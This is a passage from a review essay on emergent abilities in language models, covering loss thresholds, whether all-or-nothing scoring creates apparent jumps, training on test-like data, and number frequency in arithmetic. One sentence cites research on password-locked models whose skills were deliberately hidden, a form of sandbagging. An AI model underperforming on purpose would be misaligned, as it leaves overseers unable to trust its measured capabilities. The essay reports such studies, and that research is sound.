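(N0 / N)^α = η − L∞

N0 / N = (η − L∞)^(1/α)

N = N0 × (η − L∞)^(−1/α).

Models smaller than this score zero, and larger ones score above it. Because α is usually small, the exponent is large, and a slight change in the loss threshold moves the size threshold a long way. Suppose that α = 0.08 and L∞ = 1.7. A task with a threshold of 2.2 is 0.5 above L∞, and a task with a threshold of 2.1 is 0.4 above it. N0 cancels out of the comparison, so the harder task needs

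(0.5 / 0.4)^(1/0.08) = 1.25^12.5 ≈ 16

times as many parameters. The result depends heavily on α, though. With the 0.283 that Qin and colleagues fitted, the same change would need only 2.2 times as many.

Training on more text lowers L∞, which also lowers the size threshold. If more text reduced L∞ from 1.7 to 1.6 in the first example, a task with a loss threshold of 2.2 would need about a tenth as many parameters. This is a plausible reason why Llama 3 8B can do sums that a GPT-3 model of similar size could not.

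The derivation explains where the threshold lies but not why scores would rise steeply past it. With α = 0.08 and L∞ = 1.7, a model ten times larger than the threshold size has a loss of 2.12, only 0.08 below the threshold. Scores can therefore rise steeply between those two sizes only if f changes sharply over that small drop in loss. Du and colleagues offer no theory of f, and on GSM8K they describe scores climbing gradually once loss falls below 2.2.

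### A forecast based on size

The trade-off between size and data also helps to explain why a well-known forecast failed. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned several sizes of GPT-3 on different numbers of GSM8K's roughly 7,500 training problems, going through each set 20 times. Accuracy rose with model size and with the number of problems. They estimated that 80% accuracy would take 10¹⁶ parameters by extending the trend in size while keeping everything else fixed, including the 300 billion tokens on which all the GPT-3 models were trained. Under the loss law, improving a model by making it bigger takes more and more compute when the amount of text is fixed, and the forecast left out ways to improve it that take less.

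Cobbe and colleagues were more cautious about data, because accuracy didn't follow a straight line against the logarithm of the number of problems. They gave only a rough lower limit, that the 175-billion-parameter model would probably need at least 100 times as many problems, or about 750,000. The two small models that passed 80% in *TinyGSM* were trained on 12.3 million problems, all written by GPT-3.5, which itself scored 77.4%. So the guess that much more data would be needed held up fairly well, but the guess about model size was wrong by a factor of millions.

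One of the two small models was a verifier, which chooses among candidate answers, an idea from Cobbe and colleagues' own paper. Verifiers raised accuracy about as much as a 30-fold increase in model size, but only when there were enough training problems.

In one of their side experiments, they fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model for 100 passes through the training problems. Its loss on the test solutions soon began to get worse, but its accuracy when giving one answer per problem kept improving. This was loss during fine-tuning, not pretraining, so the result doesn't contradict Du and colleagues, but it is a reason to be cautious about using loss to predict accuracy on GSM8K.

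### Models with equal loss and unequal ability

A loss of 2.2 is meaningful only for the corpus and tokeniser that produced it. Some text is easier to predict, and a tokeniser that cuts text into longer pieces makes each piece harder to guess. A loss of 2.2 works out at 0.79 bits per byte if a token covers four bytes of text on average, but 1.06 if it covers three, which indicates a much worse model. Du and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest comparing models on a shared public text with a correction for vocabulary, which is necessary for checking a new model against their threshold.

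Later work gives some support to the idea that different models share one curve within one corpus. Qin and colleagues trained models on fresh, repeated and paraphrased text and measured how well they predicted the reference answers to GSM8K and several other benchmarks. The average over these benchmarks followed the same curve against validation loss, which is the loss on text held back from training, for every model size and kind of text. The models had at most 600 million parameters, too few to solve many GSM8K problems, so the study did not test the threshold.

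Most of the counterexamples come from changes to the architecture, and several concern mathematics. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) compared an ordinary 24-layer model with a "looped" model that runs each token through the same 12 layers twice. The looped model has parameters for half as many layers and a higher loss, 2.07 against 2.00. It was worse at recalling facts, as its loss would suggest, but scored 34.3% on a set of word-problem tests, against 29.3% for the ordinary model.

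An experiment with synthetic problems in the same paper comes close to isolating depth, which Wei and colleagues proposed as an explanation for thresholds. A one-layer model solved 24.5% of the problems. Running that layer eight times raised the score to 73.2%, the same as a model with eight separate layers. Depth seems to help reasoning in a way that average loss only partly reflects. But the advantage is not reliable. A version that looped only its middle layers had a lower loss than the fully looped model but scored just 28.3% on word problems.

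Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, found a sharper conflict with this view. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them, so adding experts increases the number of parameters with little effect on the computation per token. They trained families of these models on the same 125 billion tokens, about a quarter of them mathematical. As they added experts, training and validation loss fell and performance on TriviaQA kept improving. Performance on GSM8K improved only up to a point, beyond which models with lower loss could do worse. Among models with equal training loss, those that used more experts per token were better at reasoning. Neither reinforcement learning after pretraining nor extra computation at test time removed the pattern.

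Du and colleagues had said that their study didn't cover this kind of architecture, so the result limits their view without refuting it. This matters because many leading models now use mixtures of experts. One is GLM-4.5, released in 2025 by Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, the institutions behind the loss study. Its technical report, *GLM-4.5* (2025), notes that giving the model more attention heads, the components that draw information from earlier tokens, did not improve training loss but consistently raised scores on reasoning benchmarks. These benchmarks included MMLU, one of the four tests with a loss threshold of 2.2.

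Even ordinary models with the same loss can differ in reasoning ability. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared models that were identical except for weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero during training, and then fine-tuned them on reasoning tasks. Models with lower pretraining loss tended to reason better. But some models with similar losses scored differently, and in three of the five groups, a model with lower loss sometimes did worse than one with higher loss. Loss seems to be a good guide to large differences between models but unreliable for small ones.

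In another case, Elhady and colleagues continued training Llama 2 7B on Basque, Arabic or Indonesian, either alone or mixed with 20% English. The two versions predicted the new language almost equally well, but their scores on multiple-choice tests differed by up to seven points. Berti and colleagues describe this as a direct contradiction, but the versions had trained on different text, so it seems more like an example of why Du and colleagues set the condition that the corpus stay the same.

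More fundamentally, Berti and colleagues object that the link between loss and ability is only a correlation, and that both may have a common cause. The amount of relevant text is an obvious candidate. In Du and colleagues' runs, models trained on more text had also trained on more mathematics, so the experiment can't separate the effect of lower loss from that of more practice at arithmetic.

Other researchers argue that thresholds appear only because exact-match scoring gives no credit for partial progress. Du and colleagues responded by rescoring MMLU and C-Eval using the probability the model gave to the correct option, and the threshold at a loss of 2.2 remained. They also used the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities for all the options, so lower is better. This score improved before the threshold, but they argue that this was not real progress. On four-option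 questions, a model can lower its average score from 1.5 to 0.75 by giving every option 25% instead of always giving option A 100%, without learning anything about the questions. Only scores below 0.75 show real progress, and the models reached those only after the loss fell below 2.2.

That is a reasonable answer for multiple-choice exams. But Du and colleagues did not rescore GSM8K, where models write out several steps before giving a number, so their claim that the threshold appears under any metric is unproved for word problems. Nakamura and colleagues measured the loss on GSM8K's reference answers, and it fell along with training loss until the models had too many experts. This result and GSM8K's high rank correlation make it likely that models get closer to right solutions before their accuracy visibly rises.

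## The view that the jump comes from the scoring rule

If models get closer to right answers before their scores move, the jump may come from how researchers score the answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that a model's chance of producing each correct token improves smoothly with scale, and that all-or-nothing scoring makes this improvement look like a jump.

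### How a smooth loss becomes a jump

Suppose that the loss per token on the right answers falls as a power law in the number of parameters N:

ℓ(N) = (c / N)^α

Here c and α are positive constants. The formula has no floor, because a sum has only one right answer and a perfect model could predict it with certainty. The probability of the right token is then

p = exp(−ℓ) = exp(−(c / N)^α).

If an answer has L tokens (L stands for length here, not loss) and the model gets each one right independently with probability p, then

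exact match ≈ p^L = exp(−L × (c / N)^α).

A more forgiving score is token edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that would turn the reply into the right answer. If the reply has the right length, the expected distance is about L × (1 − p), the expected number of wrong tokens. For a five-token answer, the two scores compare like this:

| Chance of each token being right (p) | Loss per token | Exact match (p^5) | Expected wrong tokens |
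|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 3.1% | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 32.8% | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 59.0% | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 77.4% | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 95.1% | 0.05 |

A model that improves from p = 0.1 to p = 0.5 makes two fewer mistakes per answer, but its exact-match score only rises from almost zero to 3.1%. Improving from 0.5 to 0.9 removes another two mistakes and raises the score by 56 points.

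Under this formula, making the answer L times longer has the same effect as multiplying c by L^(1/α). On a graph with a logarithmic size axis, the curve for five tokens is therefore the curve for one token moved to the right, and it is no steeper. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) derives the same delay. With α = 0.5, for example, a model needs 25 times as many parameters to reach a given accuracy on five-token answers as on one-token answers. The steepness depends on α, which sets how fast the loss on sums falls as models grow. Exact match can hide early progress, but accuracy rises sharply only if the loss also falls quickly.

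### Three tests on GPT-3

Schaeffer and colleagues tested three predictions from this model on the four sizes of GPT-3 that OpenAI then offered to the public, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The GPT-3 family included InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt.

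The first test scored the same model replies in two ways. When the right answer had four or five digits, exact match showed the familiar jump as models got larger. Token edit distance showed steady improvement with size. Only the scoring can explain the difference, since the replies were identical.

Next they enlarged the test set. On a test of 200 problems, the lowest possible score above zero is 0.5%. A model with p = 0.3 would get a five-token answer right only 0.24% of the time, so it would probably score zero on that test, but it would get about 24 right out of 10,000. With enough problems, every model in the family scored above chance on both tasks, even under exact match. Sampling many answers to each problem also reveals small differences, which researchers have used for forecasting, as a later section describes. But a small test set can't explain OpenAI's original addition results,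 because those tests had 2,000 problems each and even the smallest GPT-3 got a few three-digit sums right.

The last prediction was that, as answers get longer, exact-match accuracy would fall roughly geometrically and edit distance would grow roughly in proportion to length. Both happened. This is better evidence than the change of metric, because the results could easily have differed from what the formula predicted.

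The weakness of all three tests is that they used only four models. The 13-billion-parameter GPT-3, the size at which OpenAI's original addition scores rose sharply, was not included, and the largest model had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest. A line drawn across that gap will look smooth whatever happens inside it. The tests do show that the smaller models were improving, but they don't show the shape of the curve where exact match rises sharply.

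### Some digits are much harder than others

Schaeffer and colleagues concede in a footnote that token errors are not independent, but say that the approximation still reproduces the general shape of the published curves. Independence is not needed to multiply the token probabilities. The probability of sampling an entirely correct answer is always the product of each token's probability given that the earlier tokens are correct, and the loss measures these conditional probabilities. But replacing that product with p^L requires the tokens to be about equally hard, and in arithmetic they often aren't.

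Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024), in *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily*, asked two Llama 2 models for 592 × 392, which is 232,064. Both confidently gave the correct first digit, although computing it exactly requires the whole multiplication. The models may have rounded the problem to 600 × 400. The last digit requires only 2 × 2, yet both models gave 4 in about 20% of samples. Errors in earlier digits also affected later ones. On products of two five-digit numbers, the 13-billion-parameter model's average confidence in the right last digit rose from 0.13 to 0.43 when it was given all the earlier digits, even though the last digit doesn't depend on them.

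Tokenisation can concentrate errors in one place. In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) had GPT-3.5 add numbers of seven to nine digits. When the answer was longer than either number being added, the model got only 8.25% of sums right. Almost all its wrong answers had the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. GPT-3.5's tokeniser groups digits in threes from the left, so the fourth digit begins the second token. On a mixed set of sums, using commas to align the groups raised accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8%. These failures come from one very hard position, so an average error rate per token would describe them badly.

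GPT-3, the model that Schaeffer and colleagues tested, splits numbers into tokens less regularly. Singh and Strouse give the example that 710 might be a single token while 711 is not. Two answers with the same number of digits can therefore have different values of L.

The approximation gets worse when a task has many steps. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. If a model's accuracy stayed at 99% per step, its chance of having made no mistakes would fall below 50% after 69 turns. For the best model in the comparison, Qwen3-32B, it fell below 50% within 15. Accuracy on individual steps dropped as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes after seeing their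 own earlier ones. When the researchers planted errors in the earlier replies, later accuracy fell further, even in larger models. Models trained to reason at length before answering did not show this effect.

Models can also do better than the formula predicts. An error rate of 1% per token would leave only 37% of 100-token passages free of mistakes, but *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) points out that modern models write coherent text over many pages and often correct themselves. This matters for GSM8K, where a wrong step doesn't lower the score if the model notices and fixes it. For word problems, p^L is at best a loose analogy, and Schaeffer and colleagues didn't test any word problems. For short sums, the formula correctly implies that a score that needs several digits to be right at once will lag behind the accuracy of the individual digits.

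### What partial credit measures

Jason Wei, who led the 2022 paper on emergent abilities, replied to this argument in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He accepts that some jumps disappear under a softer score but thinks exact match is often the right measure. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and although 37 may be closer than −2.591, giving it partial credit doesn't help test whether the model can add. Any rule for how much credit to give would also be arbitrary.

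In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, Koyejo takes the opposite view of a similar example. According to the article, 376 seems a much better answer to 100 + 278 than −9.34, and Koyejo proposes asking how well a model predicts each digit in turn.

Edit distance doesn't measure numerical closeness. If every digit is a token, then 379 and 978 are both one substitution away from 378, although 379 is off by 1 and 978 is off by 600. If the right answer is 1,000, a reply of 999 is off by only 1 but has no correct digits.

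A bigger problem is that a model can earn partial credit without doing any of the calculation the test is meant to measure. If Gambardella and colleagues are right about rounding, a model can get the first digit of a product by estimating its size. As models grow, better estimates would reduce the edit distance even if the models were no closer to multiplying. Some of the smooth improvement in multiplication may therefore be improvement in estimation, which is easier.

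Barak (2023), in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, illustrates the dispute with an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the athlete's jump grows steadily with training, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises from almost zero to almost one over a short period. Both measurements are correct. But Barak denies that all emergent abilities are a mirage, because many real tasks require a series of steps to succeed, and one mistake can make the later steps go wrong. On such tasks, the sharp curve shows when the model becomes useful.

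### Beyond arithmetic

Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at BIG-Bench, whose tasks use 39 preferred metrics in total. Possible emergent abilities appeared under at most five of them. In a list of emergent tasks that Wei had labelled by hand, more than 92% of the cases appeared under either exact match or multiple-choice grade, which is 1 if the model gives the correct option the highest probability and 0 otherwise.

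That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics. If nearly all of them do, nearly all the jumps would appear under those metrics whatever the cause. Schaeffer and colleagues answer that BIG-Bench often scores the same task in several ways, so jumps should have appeared under other metrics too.

A jump in performance under BLEU or ROUGE is weak evidence against the scoring explanation, even though both metrics reward partial overlap with a reference answer. Wei and colleagues had already reported such jumps on three text-generation tasks, where performance jumped under every metric that BIG-Bench supplied. But Schaeffer and colleagues found in simulations that BLEU and ROUGE scores drop steeply when the error rate per token rises a little. BLEU counts matching runs of up to four words, so a perfect three-word reply can score zero because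 it contains no run of four.

For multiple-choice tasks, Schaeffer and colleagues used LaMDA, whose outputs were public. They took tasks on which its scores jumped under the multiple-choice grade metric and rescored them with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. But Du and colleagues showed that a Brier score can improve while a model still does no better than guessing.

Schaeffer's later work also weakens the case for the Brier score. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues studied five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they measured how closely the score tracked training compute. When the score was the log-probability of the correct answer, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions in a science set. When they rescaled the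 probabilities so that the listed options added up to one, that share fell to about 40%. The Brier score, which uses those rescaled probabilities, did not raise it again. The correlation weakens because models also change how much probability they give to the wrong options as they grow, and those changes are harder to predict.

In the 2022 data on LaMDA, Wei and colleagues found that the log-probabilities of correct and incorrect options on three multiple-choice tasks rose together among the smaller models. At a certain scale the two separated, and accuracy rose. The models' answers do seem to change there, since they begin to favour the right option over the wrong ones. Arithmetic with free-form answers is a better test of the scoring argument because there is no list of options.

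Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to create jumps on purpose. They chose image models because, as far as they knew, nobody had reported sudden new abilities in them. One set of networks learned to compress and reconstruct small photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers counted only the images reconstructed to within a fixed error, the score stayed near zero and then rose sharply. They also gave networks that classify handwritten characters credit only when every image in a group was classified correctly, and this produced similar jumps.

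These experiments show that a scoring rule alone can make smooth progress look like a sudden jump. To find out whether this happened with a particular language model, researchers still have to examine that model's underlying probabilities.

### Does the loss itself bend?

In 2022, before the mirage paper appeared, Wei and colleagues measured LaMDA's cross-entropy loss on the right answers for six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, including modified arithmetic. On all six, the loss fell as models grew to about 27 billion parameters, while accuracy and the other standard scores stayed close to chance. They acknowledged that exact-match scoring might make gradual improvement look like emergence.

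They didn't think this was the whole explanation. On modified arithmetic and the other two text-writing tasks, the loss curve had an "elbow", as they call it, where accuracy took off and the loss began to fall faster. Wei says in his blog post that the loss for modified arithmetic is only slightly smoother than the accuracy. For another task, transliterating the International Phonetic Alphabet, he describes a large kink that breaks the earlier trend. If the jump in accuracy came only from passing a smooth power law through p^L, the loss would have no such kink.

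A rough calculation suggests that GPT-3's original addition scores have a bend too. Under the p^L formula, the negative logarithm of accuracy equals L × (c / N)^α, so two model sizes are enough to work out α. These are the figures for three-digit addition:

| Parameters | Accuracy | −ln(accuracy) | α since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.15% | 6.5 | |
| 6.7 billion | 0.90% | 4.7 | 0.08 |
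| 13 billion | 8.4% | 2.5 | 0.97 |
| 175 billion | 80.4% | 0.2 | 0.93 |

α is about 0.08 up to 6.7 billion parameters and more than ten times as high afterwards, whereas a single power law would give the same α in every row. The calculation is approximate, because the smallest model got only three answers right and accuracy is not quite the same as probability. But the change in α is large, and exact-match scoring can't explain it, because the calculation already allows for it.

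The smaller models may have been mostly estimating. A model that knew the size of a sum to within a hundred and guessed the last two digits would be right about 1% of the time, close to the 0.90% at 6.7 billion parameters. If models improved slowly at estimating and then faster at adding, accuracy would bend like this, while edit distance would change fairly smoothly because estimates often match the leading digits.

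Other evidence suggests that some changes remain under a continuous score. Du and colleagues still found their threshold on exam questions when they scored the probability of the correct option. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) found that small models trained on addition from different random seeds still split into successes and failures under a continuous loss. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all. Even so, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, advises checking the metric first in any claim of emergence and replacing exact match with a continuous score where possible.

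Wei's other counterexample is chain-of-thought prompting, which makes small models less accurate and large models more accurate. Stretching or squeezing the accuracy scale can't remove that reversal, because whichever prompt scores higher at a given model size will still score higher.

### A smooth curve found afterwards

A softer score that reveals a smooth curve may still not have helped anyone predict the jump. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objects that the researchers chose edit distance after seeing the results. The commenter argues that people had picked accuracy without scaling in mind, whereas a researcher looking back can usually find some measure that straightens a curve. The commenter asks which measure anyone would have chosen in advance, and what people have predicted with it since.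 Another replies that partial credit is a natural idea even for someone who knows nothing about emergence, and predicts that edit distance and Brier scores will keep showing gradual progress on most benchmarks.

The second commenter is right that edit distance isn't a contrived measure. But forecasting exact-match accuracy also requires extending the smooth curve to a larger model and converting the result back into accuracy. Schaeffer and colleagues explained the scores of existing models and didn't attempt such a forecast. Wei says that a smooth measure that predicted exact-match scores would be very significant, but that he had seen no substantial evidence of one, and that his own group had not been able to make such a prediction from its loss data.

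Converting back to accuracy requires knowing how a task breaks into parts. For adding four-digit numbers this is fairly clear, and p^L gives at least a rough answer. Barak points out that for many real tasks, nobody knows the right breakdown before a model has solved them. A researcher could then predict a larger model's loss exactly and still not know which new tasks it could do.

Schaeffer went further in public than the paper does. In Stanford HAI's *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), he says the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric, and that if artificial general intelligence emerges, "we should be able to see it coming." The paper's limitations section states that nothing in the work implies language models cannot have emergent abilities, only that some of the claimed ones appear to be mirages.

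The evidence supports the careful version of this view. On two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, the smaller GPT-3 models already got more tokens right as their size increased, so the ability was not wholly absent below a threshold on these two tasks. Improvement may still have sped up between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, as the original addition scores suggest. The token results also do not affect Wei and colleagues' claim that the smaller models' accuracy could not be used to predict when a larger one would succeed.

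## The view that the threshold reflects how much task-specific data a model has seen

Du and colleagues' experiment couldn't separate the effect of lower loss from the effect of more training on mathematics. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, argue that training on task-specific data has a large effect that most comparisons between models ignore. On this view, the threshold on a benchmark depends heavily on how much of a model's training resembled that benchmark.

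### Practice and leaked questions

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this kind of practice "training on the test task". For example, a model that trains on thousands of word problems with worked solutions has trained on GSM8K's task, even if its training text contains no GSM8K question. This differs from leakage, or contamination, in which the test questions themselves appear in the training text and the score is misleading because the model can recall answers. Practice may make a model better at word problems in general, but comparisons become unfair when one model has had much more of it than another.

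Technical reports began to mention such practices in late 2023. The pretraining text for Qwen 1.5, OLMo 1.7 and MAP-Neo included instruction data, meaning requests paired with good replies. For StableLM 2, some of the text was rewritten to look more like question answering. The Gemma and Llama 3 teams compared mixtures of text by the benchmark scores they produced, which can favour test-like text without anyone adding it on purpose.

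### Newer and older models at equal compute

The study covers 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, divided into those trained before November 2023 and those trained after. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fitted this formula to their scores:

A = α × max(0, log C − c_e) + θN + r + ε

A is accuracy, C is pretraining compute, r is the accuracy of guessing (about zero on GSM8K) and ε is noise. Below the threshold c_e, the first term is zero and accuracy stays flat. Above it, accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, with slope α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead in accuracy at equal compute. θ was 19.1 percentage points on GSM8K and 7.3 on MMLU's exam questions.

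They then fine-tuned every model for three passes over the same set of about 600,000 mathematics examples, or about 200 million tokens. That is only 0.2% as many tokens as the least-trained of the 56 models had seen in pretraining. After fine-tuning, the newer models' lead on GSM8K shrank to half a point, which is not statistically significant. Older models gained far more than newer ones, and some that had scored at chance made double-digit gains.

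Moving the dividing date to September 2023 or January 2024 gave similar results, as did dividing the models by language. Before the fine-tuning, models trained on both English and Chinese led those trained mainly on English by 12.5 points on GSM8K. The fine-tuning reduced that lead to about one point.

None of the Pythia models beat chance on GSM8K at first, but after fine-tuning, their accuracy rose with compute in much the same way as that of Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5. The larger Pythia models had evidently gained something from their extra compute, but a lack of task-specific training had kept it from showing in their original scores.

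In a control experiment, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried to reproduce the gap between newer and older models. They fine-tuned a copy of each older model that had used at least 7 × 10²¹ FLOPs, with one pass through the mathematics data. At equal compute, the copies scored 22.3 points higher on GSM8K than the originals. This is slightly more than the newer models' actual lead, as one would expect if only some newer models had been trained on similar data. Further fine-tuning of both groups reduced the difference to 0.6 points.

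They also trained a classifier to tell newer models from older ones using only compute and GSM8K accuracy. It was right 73.9% of the time. After the older models were trained on 64,000 examples, it was right 52.5% of the time, barely better than a coin toss.

### How the threshold moves

To see what practice does to the threshold, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested the older models at several points during fine-tuning and fitted the formula again each time. They also fitted a plain straight line with no threshold. The last column gives R², the share of the variation in accuracy that this line accounts for:

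| Benchmark | Fine-tuning examples | Threshold (FLOPs) | R² of a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0 | 2.2 × 10²² | 0.515 |
| GSM8K | 16,000 | 9.1 × 10²¹ | 0.673 |
| GSM8K | 64,000 | 4.2 × 10²¹ | 0.783 |
| GSM8K | 320,000 | 1.3 × 10²¹ | 0.857 |
| MMLU | 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | 0.632 |
| MMLU | 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 0.804 |
| MMLU | 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 0.913 |
| MMLU | 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 0.950 |

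The GSM8K threshold fell by a factor of about 17. For a model trained on 300 billion tokens, as Pythia was, that is a drop from about 12 billion parameters to about 700 million. A threshold remained, and the smallest Pythia model used only a tenth of the compute needed to reach it. A straight line also fit the curve better, but the lower threshold alone would improve the fit, because the flat part of the curve gets shorter as the threshold moves towards the smallest models. The better fit is therefore not independent evidence that the curve became smoother.

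Further evidence from MMLU suggests that the threshold came partly from the test's format. The usual version lists four options and asks for a letter. In the "cloze" version, the tester checks which option's text the model rates most likely to follow the question. Newer models had no significant lead on the cloze version, and accuracy rose more smoothly with compute, so many of the smaller models had apparently learned more than their lettered-option scores showed. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also converted two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, from cloze to lettered options. This gave newer models a lead of 11 to 12 points and produced thresholds between about 10²² and 10²³ FLOPs. The thresholds remained when the Brier score replaced accuracy, so the scoring rule can't fully explain them.

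GSM8K has no equivalent test. A model has to work out the answer whatever the format, so the MMLU result doesn't show that small models could already solve word problems.

### Teaching a skill or revealing it

One objection is that fine-tuning on 600,000 examples, about 80 times as many as GSM8K's own training set contains, may have taught the models to solve word problems. If so, the models below the original threshold lacked the ability before fine-tuning, and their low scores were accurate.

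After 16,000 examples, the MMLU threshold had fallen by a factor of 12 but the GSM8K threshold by only 2.4, and the GSM8K threshold was still falling between 64,000 and 320,000 examples. Greenblatt and Roger (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, deliberately hid skills in language models and found that a few good demonstrations were often enough to restore them. If small base models already had the skills for GSM8K, far fewer examples would probably have revealed them. The comparison is rough, since a skill hidden on purpose may be easier to recover than one only partly learned in pretraining.

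*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) formally distinguishes fine-tuning that teaches a model something new from fine-tuning that reveals what it already knows. The GSM8K experiment measured only accuracy, which isn't enough to tell the two apart. Still, the most plausible reading is that fine-tuning mostly revealed existing knowledge on MMLU and taught a good deal on GSM8K.

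This objection weakens the view less than it might seem, because the comparison of newer and older models requires only that all of them get the same practice, whether that practice teaches a skill or reveals one they already had. It does count against treating the GSM8K threshold as a mere artefact of the test. Practice also can't be the only factor, because accuracy still rose with pretraining compute after every model had trained on the same examples. More practice seems to lower the amount of pretraining compute a model needs, and researchers have used this relationship to forecast thresholds, as a later section describes.

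Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) acknowledged in the first version of their paper that evaluators generally need to fine-tune models a lot to put them on an equal footing, and that suitable data may be expensive or may not exist.

### What the causal claim assumes

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues can't observe how much task-related text each model was trained on, since most developers don't publish their data. To attribute the newer models' lead to this text, they assume that a model's training date affects both its compute and its exposure to such text, and that all three affect accuracy. Compute may also affect exposure, because a larger corpus is likely to contain more problems. Fine-tuning then brings every model to the same level of exposure.

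This works only if two further assumptions hold. Fine-tuning after pretraining must have roughly the same effect as mixing similar data into pretraining. The benefit of task-specific training must level off, so that a model that started with more of it has no advantage after fine-tuning. The statistical model also treats the effects as additive and linear, except that the slope for compute can change at 10²² and 10²³ FLOPs.

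Under these assumptions, practice accounts for 16.8 points of the newer models' lead on GSM8K, and all other improvements together account for none. The second estimate has a standard error of 3.2 points, so its 95% interval extends about 6 points either way, and a moderate contribution from other improvements would also fit the data.

A more serious problem is that fine-tuning might compensate for more than missing practice. If newer models were better at GSM8K because their developers had used cleaner text, the mathematics examples might still close the gap by teaching the older models what they lacked. On Level 5 of MATH, the hardest problems in a collection from mathematics competitions, fine-tuning reduced the newer models' lead only from 1.6 to 1.3 points, and the lead remained significant. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that their fine-tuning data had too little of the mathematical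 notation that MATH uses, but real improvements in the newer models would explain the result equally well.

The relation between compute and mathematics scores has kept changing in later models. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, analysed thousands of models from 2022 to 2026. For each level of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that only the best 2% of models exceed after fine-tuning or other further training. This limit stayed fairly stable over time on four of six benchmarks but kept rising on MATH Level 5. Base models scored far below the limit on MATH but close to it on a knowledge test. So compute alone doesn't determine what a model can achieve in mathematics. The rise could come from more training on mathematics, including late in pretraining, or from better training methods.

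### Numbers that appear often

If exposure matters, a model should do better at arithmetic with numbers it saw often in training. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues tested this in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022), using GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model, and two smaller models trained on the same public corpus. They counted how often each number appears in the corpus, then asked the models to add and multiply pairs of numbers, the first below 100 and the second from 1 to 50.

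With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 35.9% of multiplications right. Its accuracy was 77.6 points higher when the first number was among the most frequent tenth in its training corpus than when it was among the rarest tenth. On addition, where it got 88.2% right, the gap was 16.8 points. Even the rarest numbers appear millions of times in the corpus. Brown and colleagues had searched GPT-3's training text for complete test sums, but that check can't detect an effect of how often individual numbers appear.

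Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim, and frequency is not the only possible cause of the 77.6-point gap. As *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, small and round numbers dominate ordinary text, and these are also easier to multiply. Difficulty probably explains part of the gap but perhaps not all, since GPT-J's accuracy differed by more than 20 points between 23 and 24, which are almost the same size.

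The smaller models did well only on the most frequent numbers, so average accuracy may rise with scale partly because larger models succeed on rarer numbers too. The accuracy gap between common and rare numbers can also close when the rule is simple. With eight examples in its prompt, GPT-J converted decades to years, which only requires appending a zero, almost perfectly regardless of how frequent the numbers were.

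Changing the training text gives better evidence of cause and effect. In *Nothing from Something* (2026), researchers removed text containing numbers or arithmetic symbols from a pretraining corpus, then trained one model on the filtered text and another on an unfiltered sample of the same size. The model trained on unfiltered text was significantly better at predicting arithmetic problems. This confirms that exposure matters, but removing all such text is a much cruder change than making some numbers rarer.

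Larger models may also need less exposure. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) studied factual relations, such as a country and its currency, and measured how often the two terms had to appear together before a model represented the relation in a simple, nearly linear form. Two models with 6 and 7 billion parameters needed far fewer occurrences than a 1-billion-parameter model. Three models are too few to establish a rule, and arithmetic may work differently. If arithmetic does follow the same pattern, the thresholds in size and exposure could be a single threshold that depends on both.

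### Memorised test questions

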